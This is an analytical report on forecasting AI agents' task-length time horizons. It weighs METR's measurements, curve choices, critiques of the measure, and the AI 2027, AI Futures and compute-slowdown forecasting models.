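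The flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could explain some of the recent speed, because models crossed it in 2023 and 2024. But growth remained fast afterwards. On Time Horizon 1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had one of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months. Two models with wide intervals can't establish a trend, but the flat stretch can't explain all of the speed.

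Forecasters can also combine the two paces. In January 2026, Cotra started from a horizon of about five hours and calculated that the pace since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth might have been faster, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. For forecasts a year or two ahead, the pace since 2023 seems a sensible default because it covers more models than the line since 2024 and does not depend on the one-step tasks. For longer forecasts, the long-run pace deserves more weight, since two or three years of fast growth are weak evidence about the next five years.

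### Why METR fits an exponential

Kwa and colleagues compared the exponential curve with two other simple curves. A linear trend would add the same number of minutes to the horizon every year. On a hyperbolic trend, the horizon would grow ever faster and become infinite on a particular date. Both fitted the models from 2019 to 2025 poorly, while the exponential explained at least 96% of the variation. More flexible curves would have fitted at least as well, but Kwa and colleagues thought that these would mostly fit noise, with only 12 leading models in the data.

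METR also rejects an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off. It has seen no sign of levelling off, and without one the data cannot show where the ceiling is. Suppose the horizon is heading for a ceiling of 100 hours. When an exponential trend reached 12 hours, the S-shaped curve would be at 10.7, a difference far too small for METR to detect. When the exponential reached a working month (167 hours), the S-shaped curve would be at only 63 hours, and it would never reach 167.

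METR's argument is therefore a good reason not to forecast a plateau at any particular length, but only weak evidence that there won't be one. The exponential trend must also fail eventually if AI ever matches experts on tasks of every length, because AI's horizon would then be infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity.

### What a forecast date assumes

Anyone who uses such a date to predict what agents will do at work relies on six assumptions:

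- The measure is valid, so that each doubling of human time is a comparable step in difficulty, including at lengths that nobody has tested.
- The trend lasts, so the doubling time stays the same until the target date, although Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI is already speeding up its own development.
- The mix of tasks stays the same, so that the longer tasks differ from those behind the trend only in length.
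- The chosen success rate is high enough for the job.
- Success on the task suite transfers to real work.
- Running the agent and checking its results costs less than having a person do the task.

The assumption about the task mix is already doubtful for forecasts that start from the November measurement, because the 40 hours and the 131-day doubling time come from different task suites.

Imperfect transfer from benchmarks to real work may delay the forecast date or change the pace of progress. Naam found a 33-fold gap between projected horizons and OpenAI's internal one. If that gap stayed constant, real work would lag the projections by about 22 months, at 131 days per doubling. But Naam reports that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. If so, the horizon on real work takes longer to double, and adding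 a fixed delay to the benchmark forecast will not correct it.

When Kwa and colleagues measured the direct cost of running agents, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth as much as having an engineer do the same work. They based the human cost on pay of about $144 an hour.

Checking an agent's work can take longer than doing the task by hand. On the real repairs from METR's own code, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review an attempt. If half of an agent's attempts are good, a maintainer has to review two on average to get one good repair, which takes seven minutes. Even if the agent were free to run, using it would waste time on a repair the maintainer could make in five minutes, but it would save 13 minutes on a 20-minute repair. These figures are only illustrative, because easier repairs were also quicker to review.

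People won't necessarily give agents month-long tasks as soon as agents can complete them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An employer might still use such a model for a first draft, but would be unlikely to let it work on a project unsupervised for a month. Even when an agent is good enough, someone has to decide who is responsible for its mistakes and give it access to the company's systems.

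The two dates can be far apart in experts' forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, discusses a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Some of this 69-year gap probably comes from the wording, as different phrasings of the same question moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

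### The case for and against extending trends

Extending a trend does not require the forecaster to identify every cause, which is a large advantage over reasoning from causes. Many separate improvements can add up to steady growth even when nobody could have predicted any one of them. For example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, although engineers had to keep finding new ways to make them smaller. Critics can also check a published trend, whereas an expert's intuition may be hard to examine.

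But a trend can end without warning in the data. Processor clock speeds also rose exponentially for decades, then stalled in the mid-2000s because faster chips produced too much heat. An engineer who understood the heat problem could forecast the stall better than someone who only extended the trend line. A trend fitted to a few years of data can also give the wrong pace. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Amodei and Hernandez, which found that the computing power used to train leading AI systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Later work put the doubling time at 6 to 10 months. Over six years, the 2018 estimate implies about 21 doublings, while the later one implies 7 to 12.

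Sarma and colleagues think some inputs to AI forecasts have predictive value. Trends in computing power follow from the economics of hardware, and the relation between computing power and model performance has been fairly regular. They are more critical of benchmarks, which often saturate within two years and whose answers may leak into training data. The field also has few forecasts old enough to check, so nobody knows how much to trust its methods.

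They recommend using forecasts to decide which possible futures to prepare for, and setting observable events that would make planners reconsider. One of their examples is AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Two working weeks are 80 hours, which is one doubling from the November measurement. If task length doubles every 131 days, agents would reach 80 hours on tasks like METR's around the end of March 2027.

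## How task length relates to the chance of success

A forecast of when agents will reach a given 50% horizon is of limited use to someone who needs them to succeed nine times out of ten. To work out the date for 90% success, a forecaster has to know how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's logistic curve describes this fall but doesn't explain it. If an agent can do an eight-hour task, it isn't obvious why a sixteen-hour task should be harder, since it could be just two eight-hour tasks in a row.

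### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. If its chance of getting through one minute is s, its chance of getting through t minutes is s multiplied by itself t times. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the agent has a half-life: the task length at which its chance of success has fallen to 50%. That is its 50% horizon, or T50 for short, and the rule becomes:

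chance of success = 2^(−length/T50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 70% becomes 49%. To find the horizon at some other success rate p, set the formula equal to p and take logarithms:

horizon at p = T50 · ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, which is about a third of it. For the 99% horizon, the ratio is 0.0145, or 1/69. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which was METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, would have an 80% horizon of about 3.9 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate divides the horizon by about ten, so the 99.9% horizon would be about one minute.

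Ord used these ratios to calculate that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. If they double every 131 days, the pace since 2023, the lag is a little over two years.

Ord reasons that a task consists of many steps and the agent has to get all of them right. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The theory explains why the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same pace. If the failure rate halves every seven months, the horizons at all success rates double every seven months. But the theory treats any single failure as the end of the attempt, which implies that agents hardly ever recover from a mistake.

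Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents. They fitted about as well as the logistic curves, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two, though Ord judged the fit by eye and ran no formal test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Given the noise in the data, that is close to the 0.32 that Ord's theory predicts. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the ratio is usually lower than the theory predicts.

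A constant failure rate describes people's results less well. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on only about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

### Failure rates that fall during a task

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which statisticians use to study how long patients or machine parts survive. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

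chance of success = 2^(−(length/T50)^k)

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. When k is above 1, the risk of failure rises during the task, as it does for a car part that wears out. When k is below 1, the risk falls, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first.

Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. More capable models failed less at every stage, but their k was no lower. Ord accepted the result within two weeks and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate. Ord was persuaded because k was clearly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have meant little, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well as a simpler one.

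A mix of easy and hard tasks can make an agent's failure rate seem to fall as tasks get longer, even if the rate is constant on every individual task, as Ord had already pointed out in 2025. A falling rate therefore does not necessarily mean that agents correct their mistakes, or that people are better at it. Suppose half of the tasks are hard and half are easy, and an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on the hard ones and 16 hours on the easy ones. It succeeds on 45% of four-hour tasks. If the overall failure rate were constant, it would succeed on 45% squared, or 20%, of eight-hour tasks. It actually succeeds on 36%, because nearly all its successes at that length are on easy tasks.

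This mixing of easy and hard tasks seems to matter a lot in METR's data. Drew Nguyen and Fithian looked at how often repeated runs of one agent on one task all succeeded or all failed. If the agent's chance of success depended only on task length, this would have happened in about 60% of cases, but it happened in 83%. Tasks of the same length must therefore differ greatly in how hard they are for a given agent, so a k below 1 is weak evidence that agents recover from their mistakes. The human figure has a similar problem, since it combines people of different skill.

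### Reliability above 80%

The choice of curve has little effect on the predicted chance of success near the 50% horizon but a large effect far from it. The table below applies three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The logistic curve uses the slope from the earlier invented example, b = 0.6.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of success on a working month (167 hours) |
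|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 1 in 15,000 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 3.5% |
| Logistic, b = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 3.6 minutes | 9% |

METR's data aren't enough to tell which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven, with the logistic slightly better overall. Yet according to Ord, when both curves are fitted to real results, the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic does. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

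METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than METR's whole suite contained at the time. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no agent could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

An employer with one particular job in mind has an easier problem, because they can test the agent on that job directly and don't need a success curve. An agent whose true success rate is 99% has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 attempts without a failure, so an agent that gets through 300 varied examples of the job without a failure is probably at least that reliable. For now, such a trial is much better evidence that the agent can be trusted with the job than any published horizon is.

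Agents' reliability can also be compared with that of people, who fail many long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* estimates the task length at which an agent and people succeed equally often. This length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The trend suggested that agents would match people at all task lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027.

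Much of this speed may come from human success falling more gradually with task length than agents' success does, so that a small improvement in an agent moves the crossing point a long way. If the human curve is 72% as steep as the agents' curves, each doubling of the 50% horizon moves the crossing point by 1/(1 − 0.72), or 3.6 doublings. That would account for the whole difference between the doubling times of 6.8 and 1.9 months. METR also says that the people it timed often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, which makes human reliability look lower than it is and puts the crossing point at too long a task length.

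### How much the modelling choices matter

METR has also tested its own modelling choices. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the statistician Alexander Barry fitted 11 alternative curves to the same data. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The estimates for other models changed less, because more of the suite's tasks were beyond those models' ability.

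Part of Opus 4.6's 12-hour 50% horizon came from careless mistakes on trivial tasks. When Barry altered its record so that it succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the new record was strictly better. A steep logistic curve gives very easy tasks almost no chance of failure, so when an agent occasionally fails one, the fitted curve has to be shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer. Removing those failures allowed a steeper curve, which crossed 50% sooner but almost doubled the 80% horizon to more than two hours.

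Errors in the task lengths also affect the estimated horizon. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times were within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of 4. The longest recorded lengths are probably overestimates, as the highest values in noisy data usually are. To correct for this, Barry added increasing amounts of noise to the lengths and extrapolated the change in the horizon back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7.6, though Barry could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. The same correction applied to METR's private tasks alone gave a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

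Other corrections lengthen the horizons instead. Counting people's failed attempts, as ErnestScribbler did, lengthens them by more than a quarter. Nobody has published an analysis that makes all these corrections together, so it is not clear that METR's horizons are too long overall.

The effect on forecasts is modest. At 131 days per doubling, a horizon of 7.6 hours instead of 12 delays a forecast date by about three months, and a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes delays it by about five months. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in the human times in the final results, the intervals around models' horizons widened by only 14%, and the doubling time barely changed. Barry thinks the selection of tasks is a larger source of error than any choice of curve, because it often doubles or halves a horizon.

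### Equal multiples and unequal steps

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in this formula with a flexible curve, called a spline, and fitted its shape to the data. The curve could rise quickly at some task lengths and slowly at others, but it had to be the same for all 26 AI models.

A second version used item-response theory, which designers of school tests use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. It gave each task a difficulty that depended on the task's length, its family and something particular to the task. Nguyen and Fithian then used both versions to predict results on task families they had left out of the fitting. Both did better than the best straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy.

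In this analysis, difficulty stayed flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long and rose fairly steadily with length outside that range. When a model's time horizon went from 4 minutes to 15, its chance of success barely improved on tasks of any length, though METR's chart shows this as almost two doublings.

Part of the reason may be how people spend their time on short tasks. METR watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Some 15-minute tasks may therefore involve only 5 minutes of work on the problem itself.

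The flat stretch matters less for forecasts made today, because the best models are long past it. All the methods gave nearly the same success curves for the strongest models in the data. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart is therefore a good record of how fast ability has grown, even where its figures in minutes are misleading.

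The finding is a bigger problem for forecasts about longer tasks. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond that length. If difficulty again barely rises between week-long and month-long tasks, agents will get through that range quickly and seem to make sudden progress. If it rises steeply there, horizons may stall even while agents keep improving at the usual pace.

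### Growth curves that fit equally well

Uncertainty about the growth curve has a larger effect on forecasts for distant dates. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, also used an item-response model but included growth over time in it. Moss tried four growth curves, which all fitted the Time Horizon 1.1 data about equally well: a steady exponential, two curves that could speed up, and an S-shaped curve that levels off.

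With steady growth, projected horizons doubled every 4.3 months and reached one month in September 2028 on average. The quadratic curve, which speeds up, reached one month in November 2027. Some forecasters use a horizon of 125 years as a threshold for automating programming. On average, steady growth reached that length in July 2032 and the quadratic curve reached it in December 2029. The S-shaped curve almost never reached either length.

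Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's original paper, replied that METR has data back to 2019 and that some of these curves would probably fit the early models badly. Moss refitted the curves to the full data, and they still fitted about equally well. So the good fit of an exponential is no reason to rule out moderate acceleration or an eventual plateau. This is consistent with METR's earlier rejection of hyperbolic growth, because Moss's accelerating curves are much milder.

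Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean either the length at which an agent has an 80% chance on a task of typical difficulty or the length at which its success rate averages 80% over all tasks of that length. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on a typical one-hour task, or odds of 4 to 1. If its odds are twenty times worse on half of all one-hour tasks and twenty times better on the other half, its chances are 17% and 99%, which average only 58%. The average is the more relevant figure for someone who gives an agent whatever work comes up.

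For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on typical tasks and 0.8 minutes averaged over all tasks. METR's figure was 15 minutes. Moss assumed that METR's method gave the horizon for typical tasks, but Kwa pointed out that METR fits its curve to the results on all tasks, easy and hard, so its figure should be closer to the average. Moss conceded that the assumption was wrong but did not concede that METR's figure was a true average.

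Barry had built a similar model that also averaged over tasks, and it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. Barry suspected that Moss had counted errors in researchers' time estimates as real differences in difficulty. Barry's analysis and the 11 alternative curves, most of which gave longer 80% horizons, make it unlikely that METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long. They may even be too short.

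### Whether length measures difficulty

All these re-analyses use human time as the scale, but *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that the difficulty of a task is not in general a function of the time it takes. If horizons measured something basic about the ability to act, they should also help describe differences between people, but it is hard to see how a longer horizon would explain the achievements of Isaac Newton or James Watt.

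In METR's suite, task length predicts difficulty well across a wide range of lengths but only moderately across a narrow one. Readers of shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) calculated that length explained 83% of the variation in models' average success across all tasks, but only 51% without the one-step tasks that take people less than a minute. A METR researcher correctly replied that narrowing the range of lengths lowers this figure in any noisy data. The slope of the relation also stayed almost the same. But about half of the variation among tasks longer than a minute still comes from something other than length.

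The chance of success may also depend on a task's subject. shash42 pointed out that the best models' horizons during 2025 were between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours and never on the six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. Its horizon may therefore have reflected a weakness in cybersecurity more than difficulty with long tasks. Developers were already training models for cybersecurity and machine learning work, so they could have lengthened their models' horizons considerably without making them better at long tasks in general.

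shash42 also showed that the exponential trend can be recovered from each model's overall percentage score and the distribution of task lengths, without knowing which tasks the model solved. A METR researcher agreed that the trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve. It appears because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over a logarithmic scale and models' scores have risen at a steady rate. For example, scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5 correspond to a near tripling of the horizon.

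This doesn't make the trend circular, because scores could have stopped rising and long tasks could have turned out no harder than short ones. But whether nine percentage points represent a tripling of ability depends on how much one trusts the time humans take as a scale for ability.

Witkin (2026), in *Against the METR graph*, criticizes how METR measured human times. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks and timed about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, so slow workers earned more, although it also offered bonuses for speed. Witkin argues that these problems affect some tasks more than others. Experts might save little time on short tasks and a lot on long ones, in which case the true doubling time is longer than METR's estimate.

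METR gives a partial answer in its January list of limitations, arguing that the task lengths cover a range of about 10,000-fold, so errors that grow with length should not change the trend much. A rough calculation supports this only in part. Suppose experts are no faster than METR's testers on the shortest tasks but 18 times faster on the longest, with the advantage growing evenly in between. The range then shrinks from 13.3 doublings to 9.1, and a doubling time of 131 days becomes 191 days. Growth would still be exponential, but nearly a third slower. METR concedes that if it has misjudged the longest tasks, most of which nobody has timed, it may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

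Witkin also estimated that almost two thirds of the tasks from HCAST, the largest collection in the suite, might have appeared in some form in models' training data. Barry checked the effect of this by leaving out the tasks that METR knows to be public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to just over seven hours, because the model had done extremely well on the public machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems. The check is incomplete because Witkin counts more tasks as exposed than METR does.

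METR concedes much of the main objection. It notes that OpenAI found no relation between the price of a job and a model's chance of success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs. Price should roughly track an engineer's hours, and METR doesn't know why it failed to predict success. METR also tends to build tasks that models can't do yet but might within a year or two, which could bias its selection of tasks. And developers can train models on any kind of task that a computer can grade, so METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the developers' training tasks to avoid overstating what models do in real work.

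METR defends the long-run rate of growth on software and research tasks, not the exact horizon of any particular model. The re-analyses support that position, since the doubling time has held up under changes to the curve, the human times and the one-step tasks. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the chart. But none of those tests shows that a week-long task outside the suite will be about as hard as one inside it.

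### Whether year-long tasks exist

At the longest lengths, the scale may fail for a different reason. Cotra argues that very few tasks are intrinsically a year long in the way that fixing a simple bug is intrinsically an hour long. A test of a hundred easy sums is a hundred 30-second tasks, and most large software projects may similarly be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. A possible exception is working on one mathematical conjecture for a year before making a breakthrough. If Cotra is right, agents won't need a one-year horizon to do most year-long projects, and the forecast date for that horizon will be later than the date when agents can do those projects.

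Dividing a project into parts makes success more likely only if the parts are checked and failed ones can be retried. If a 160-hour project is split into four equal parts, an agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing each part and therefore a 6% chance of completing all four, the same as Ord's formula gives for the undivided project. If a test catches every failed part and the agent can attempt each part up to five times, its chance rises to 97% per part and 88% for the whole project.

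However, this assumes that the agent could succeed if it tried again. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If each part of a project has a one-in-three chance of being like that, a four-part project has only a 20% chance of containing no such parts, and more attempts won't raise it. The agent would have to find another way to divide the work.

Evidence from software suggests that checking makes a large difference. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons on software tasks with easily checked results are around 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and that a factor well above 100 is plausible. The author had expected a factor of about 4. A factor of 20 would raise METR's 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 to 240 hours, or six working weeks. This is what one would expect if agents can break up long work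 and repair the parts that fail, provided they can tell which parts failed.

Much long work has no such check. METR notes that most tasks that take people months require collaboration, while every task in its suite is self-contained. *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues that a project is more than a collection of smaller tasks. It objects to the hopeful view that once an agent has skills such as planning and noticing mistakes for medium-sized projects, those skills will be enough for projects of any size. Cotra partly shares this objection.

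Cotra guesses that dividing up a six-month project would take two months. If so, an agent would need a horizon of two months rather than six to do the project. That is 1.6 fewer doublings, so if the horizon doubles every 131 days, agents would get there about seven months sooner, which is useful, but task length would still matter a lot.

If the time a team needs measures a task's difficulty better than the time one person needs, horizons in one person's time should start to grow faster than exponentially once tasks are long enough to divide among several people, somewhere beyond 20 hours. In March, Cotra expected this to begin "about now" if the idea was right, and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

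In its November results, METR estimated the best models' time horizon at about 40 hours, up from 12 hours nine months earlier. That is a doubling about every five months, which is no faster than before. The comparison is rough because the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain and the two figures come from different task suites, but there is no sign yet of the predicted acceleration.

The boldest version of the idea, which is still untested, applies to agents that can do 80-hour tasks consistently rather than half the time. If "consistently" means 80% success, and the 80% horizon remains about a fifth of the 50% horizon, such an agent would need a 50% horizon of around 400 hours. If the 50% horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, it would reach that length at the beginning of 2028.

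## Forecasts in which the pace of progress changes

Extending a trend line assumes that progress will continue at its past pace. Some forecasters instead model the causes of that pace, mainly the computing power that AI companies buy and the research that people and AI do with it. Depending on how they expect these causes to change, they predict the same milestone years earlier or later than the trend line does.

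### Doublings that get shorter

Growth is superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the simplest version, each doubling takes a fixed share r less time. If the first takes time D, then:

time for n doublings = (D/r) · (1 − (1 − r)^n)

If the first doubling takes D = 4 months and each later one takes r = 10% less time than the one before, the second takes 3.6 months and the third 3.24. The first ten doublings take 26 months, instead of 40 at a constant pace, and the next ten take only 9 more. All later doublings also fit within the first D/r = 40 months, so the projected horizon becomes infinite at 40 months.

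An infinite horizon would mean only that the agent succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length. Forecasters expect growth of this kind mainly for two reasons, which a commenter gave below Ngo's post: skills carry over from long tasks to longer ones, and AI helps to develop better AI. Somebody who can run a two-year project can probably run a four-year one, while a beginner who can do one-hour tasks may have a lot to learn before doing two-hour ones. If skills carry over in this way, horizons grow at an accelerating rate even when models improve at a steady pace. If AI speeds up research, the models themselves also improve faster.

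Nobody can measure r well, because it has little effect at first. Starting from METR's 40 hours in November 2026, with the same D and r, the horizon reaches a working month after 7.8 months, compared with 8.2 if r were zero. That difference of about two weeks is far too small to see in METR's data. Later, r has a much larger effect. If it is 5%, the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months instead of 40, and if it is zero, the horizon never becomes infinite.

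### AI 2027 and titotal's critique

The best-known forecast to use such a curve accompanied AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation. In the scenario, AI takes over its own development during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. The accompanying timelines forecast estimated when the first big milestone, a superhuman coder, would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do the programming of an AI company's best engineers, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies.

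One of the forecast's methods started from METR's time horizons. The forecasters estimated how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need, then simulated many possible paths to it. On some paths the doubling time stayed constant, and on many others each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The forecasters also assumed that AI would speed up research along the way, which made the predicted date even earlier.

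Not everyone on the AI 2027 team expected the superhuman coder by 2027. With co-author Eli Lifland's settings, the forecasting model gave a median of December 2028, but his own median was 2030, to allow for factors the model had missed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* put Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, at 2028. Other team members' medians were later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The post suggested treating the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed.

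In June 2025 a critic writing as titotal published a detailed critique of the timelines model. The main objection was that when all the remaining doublings fit into D/r, the date at which the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon. With the numbers above, an agent with a one-second horizon today and an agent with a one-day horizon would both reach an infinite horizon in 40 months. A forecast presented as an extrapolation from measured horizons should depend on them more than this. titotal also argued that the curve fitted past horizons badly when run backwards, and that the general reasons given for expecting acceleration did not justify this particular formula.

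Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and promised to change the model's description, but said superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. He first wrote that the critique would not move the team's overall median much, then added that it plausibly would. The authors also challenged critics to produce a better forecast.

titotal was right about the formula. Choosing r = 10% comes close to choosing the date, and no data supported 10% over 5%. But this doesn't show that growth will stay exponential. It means that readers should treat the model's early dates as the authors' judgment about acceleration and not as something that follows from METR's measurements.

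### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full coding automation about three to five years later. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help before that point.

The new model centers on effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Training computing power grows as companies buy chips. Efficiency grows through research, which needs people or AI to write the code, computing power for experiments, and research taste, the ability to pick experiments worth running. As AI models improve, they take over more of the coding and then more of the choice of experiments. This speeds up research, so effective compute rises faster and the next models are better still. But good ideas get harder to find and experiments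 still need computing power, which limits the speedup.

The Automated Coder replaced the superhuman coder as the milestone. It is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The modellers originally estimated when it would arrive by choosing an 80% time horizon that such an AI would need. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo reduced this required horizon from three years to one, and the team cut its estimate of the current doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

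A simplified calculation shows the effect of choices like these. METR's latest 50% horizon is about 40 hours. If that is about five times the 80% horizon, as is usual, the 80% horizon is about 8 hours. It would then need eight doublings to reach one working year and nine and a half to reach three.

| Pace from November 2026 | 80% horizon of one year | 80% horizon of three years |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4 months | July 2029 | January 2030 |
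| Each takes 5% less time than the last | February 2029 | June 2029 |
| Each takes 10% less time than the last | October 2028 | End of 2028 |

Kokotajlo's change in the required horizon shifts the forecast date by about six months without acceleration, and by less than three months with r = 10%. The table leaves out the research loop, which would make every date earlier.

By August 2026 the modellers trusted time horizons less. They did not know which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did, and they noted that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is. They therefore also used AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work) to forecast the milestone, and gave uplift the most weight.

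As an example of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain over working without AI (the uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The weak point is the estimate of today's uplift. In surveys, Anthropic's employees put theirs at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. A METR study of programmers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

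METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model that uses the structure of the AI Futures Model with deliberately conservative assumptions. It has no separate stage of full coding automation and no superhuman research taste. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. Most of its simulations produce between 300 and 3,000 times as much research by 2035. A forecaster can therefore reject the most dramatic parts of the AI Futures Model and still expect a very large acceleration several years later.

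### If computing power grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a similar model to argue that horizons may grow more slowly. Companies' spending on computing power has grown exponentially since 2019, but at some point they will run short of money, chips or time to build data centres.

The argument has three steps. An agent's horizon depends on effective compute. Training methods improve through experiments, and what limits researchers is computing power for experiments, not the number of researchers. And from 2019 to 2025, both horizons and computing power grew at constant rates. From these, Whitfill and colleagues derive:

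growth rate of horizon = e · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of computing power

Here e measures how much the horizon lengthens with more training when the methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 0.454, so training with ten times as much computing power makes the horizon 10^0.454, or 2.8, times as long. The ratio λ/β measures how much the methods improve with more experiments, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Since e and λ/β are both constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power. If computing power grows half as fast, a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen.

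To check whether e is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share their training methods and differ mainly in computing power. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with computing power along nearly straight lines of similar slope. These lines explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model divided its computing power between size and training data. But the lines bent slightly downwards at the top, and most of the horizons came from other benchmarks rather than direct tests on METR's tasks.

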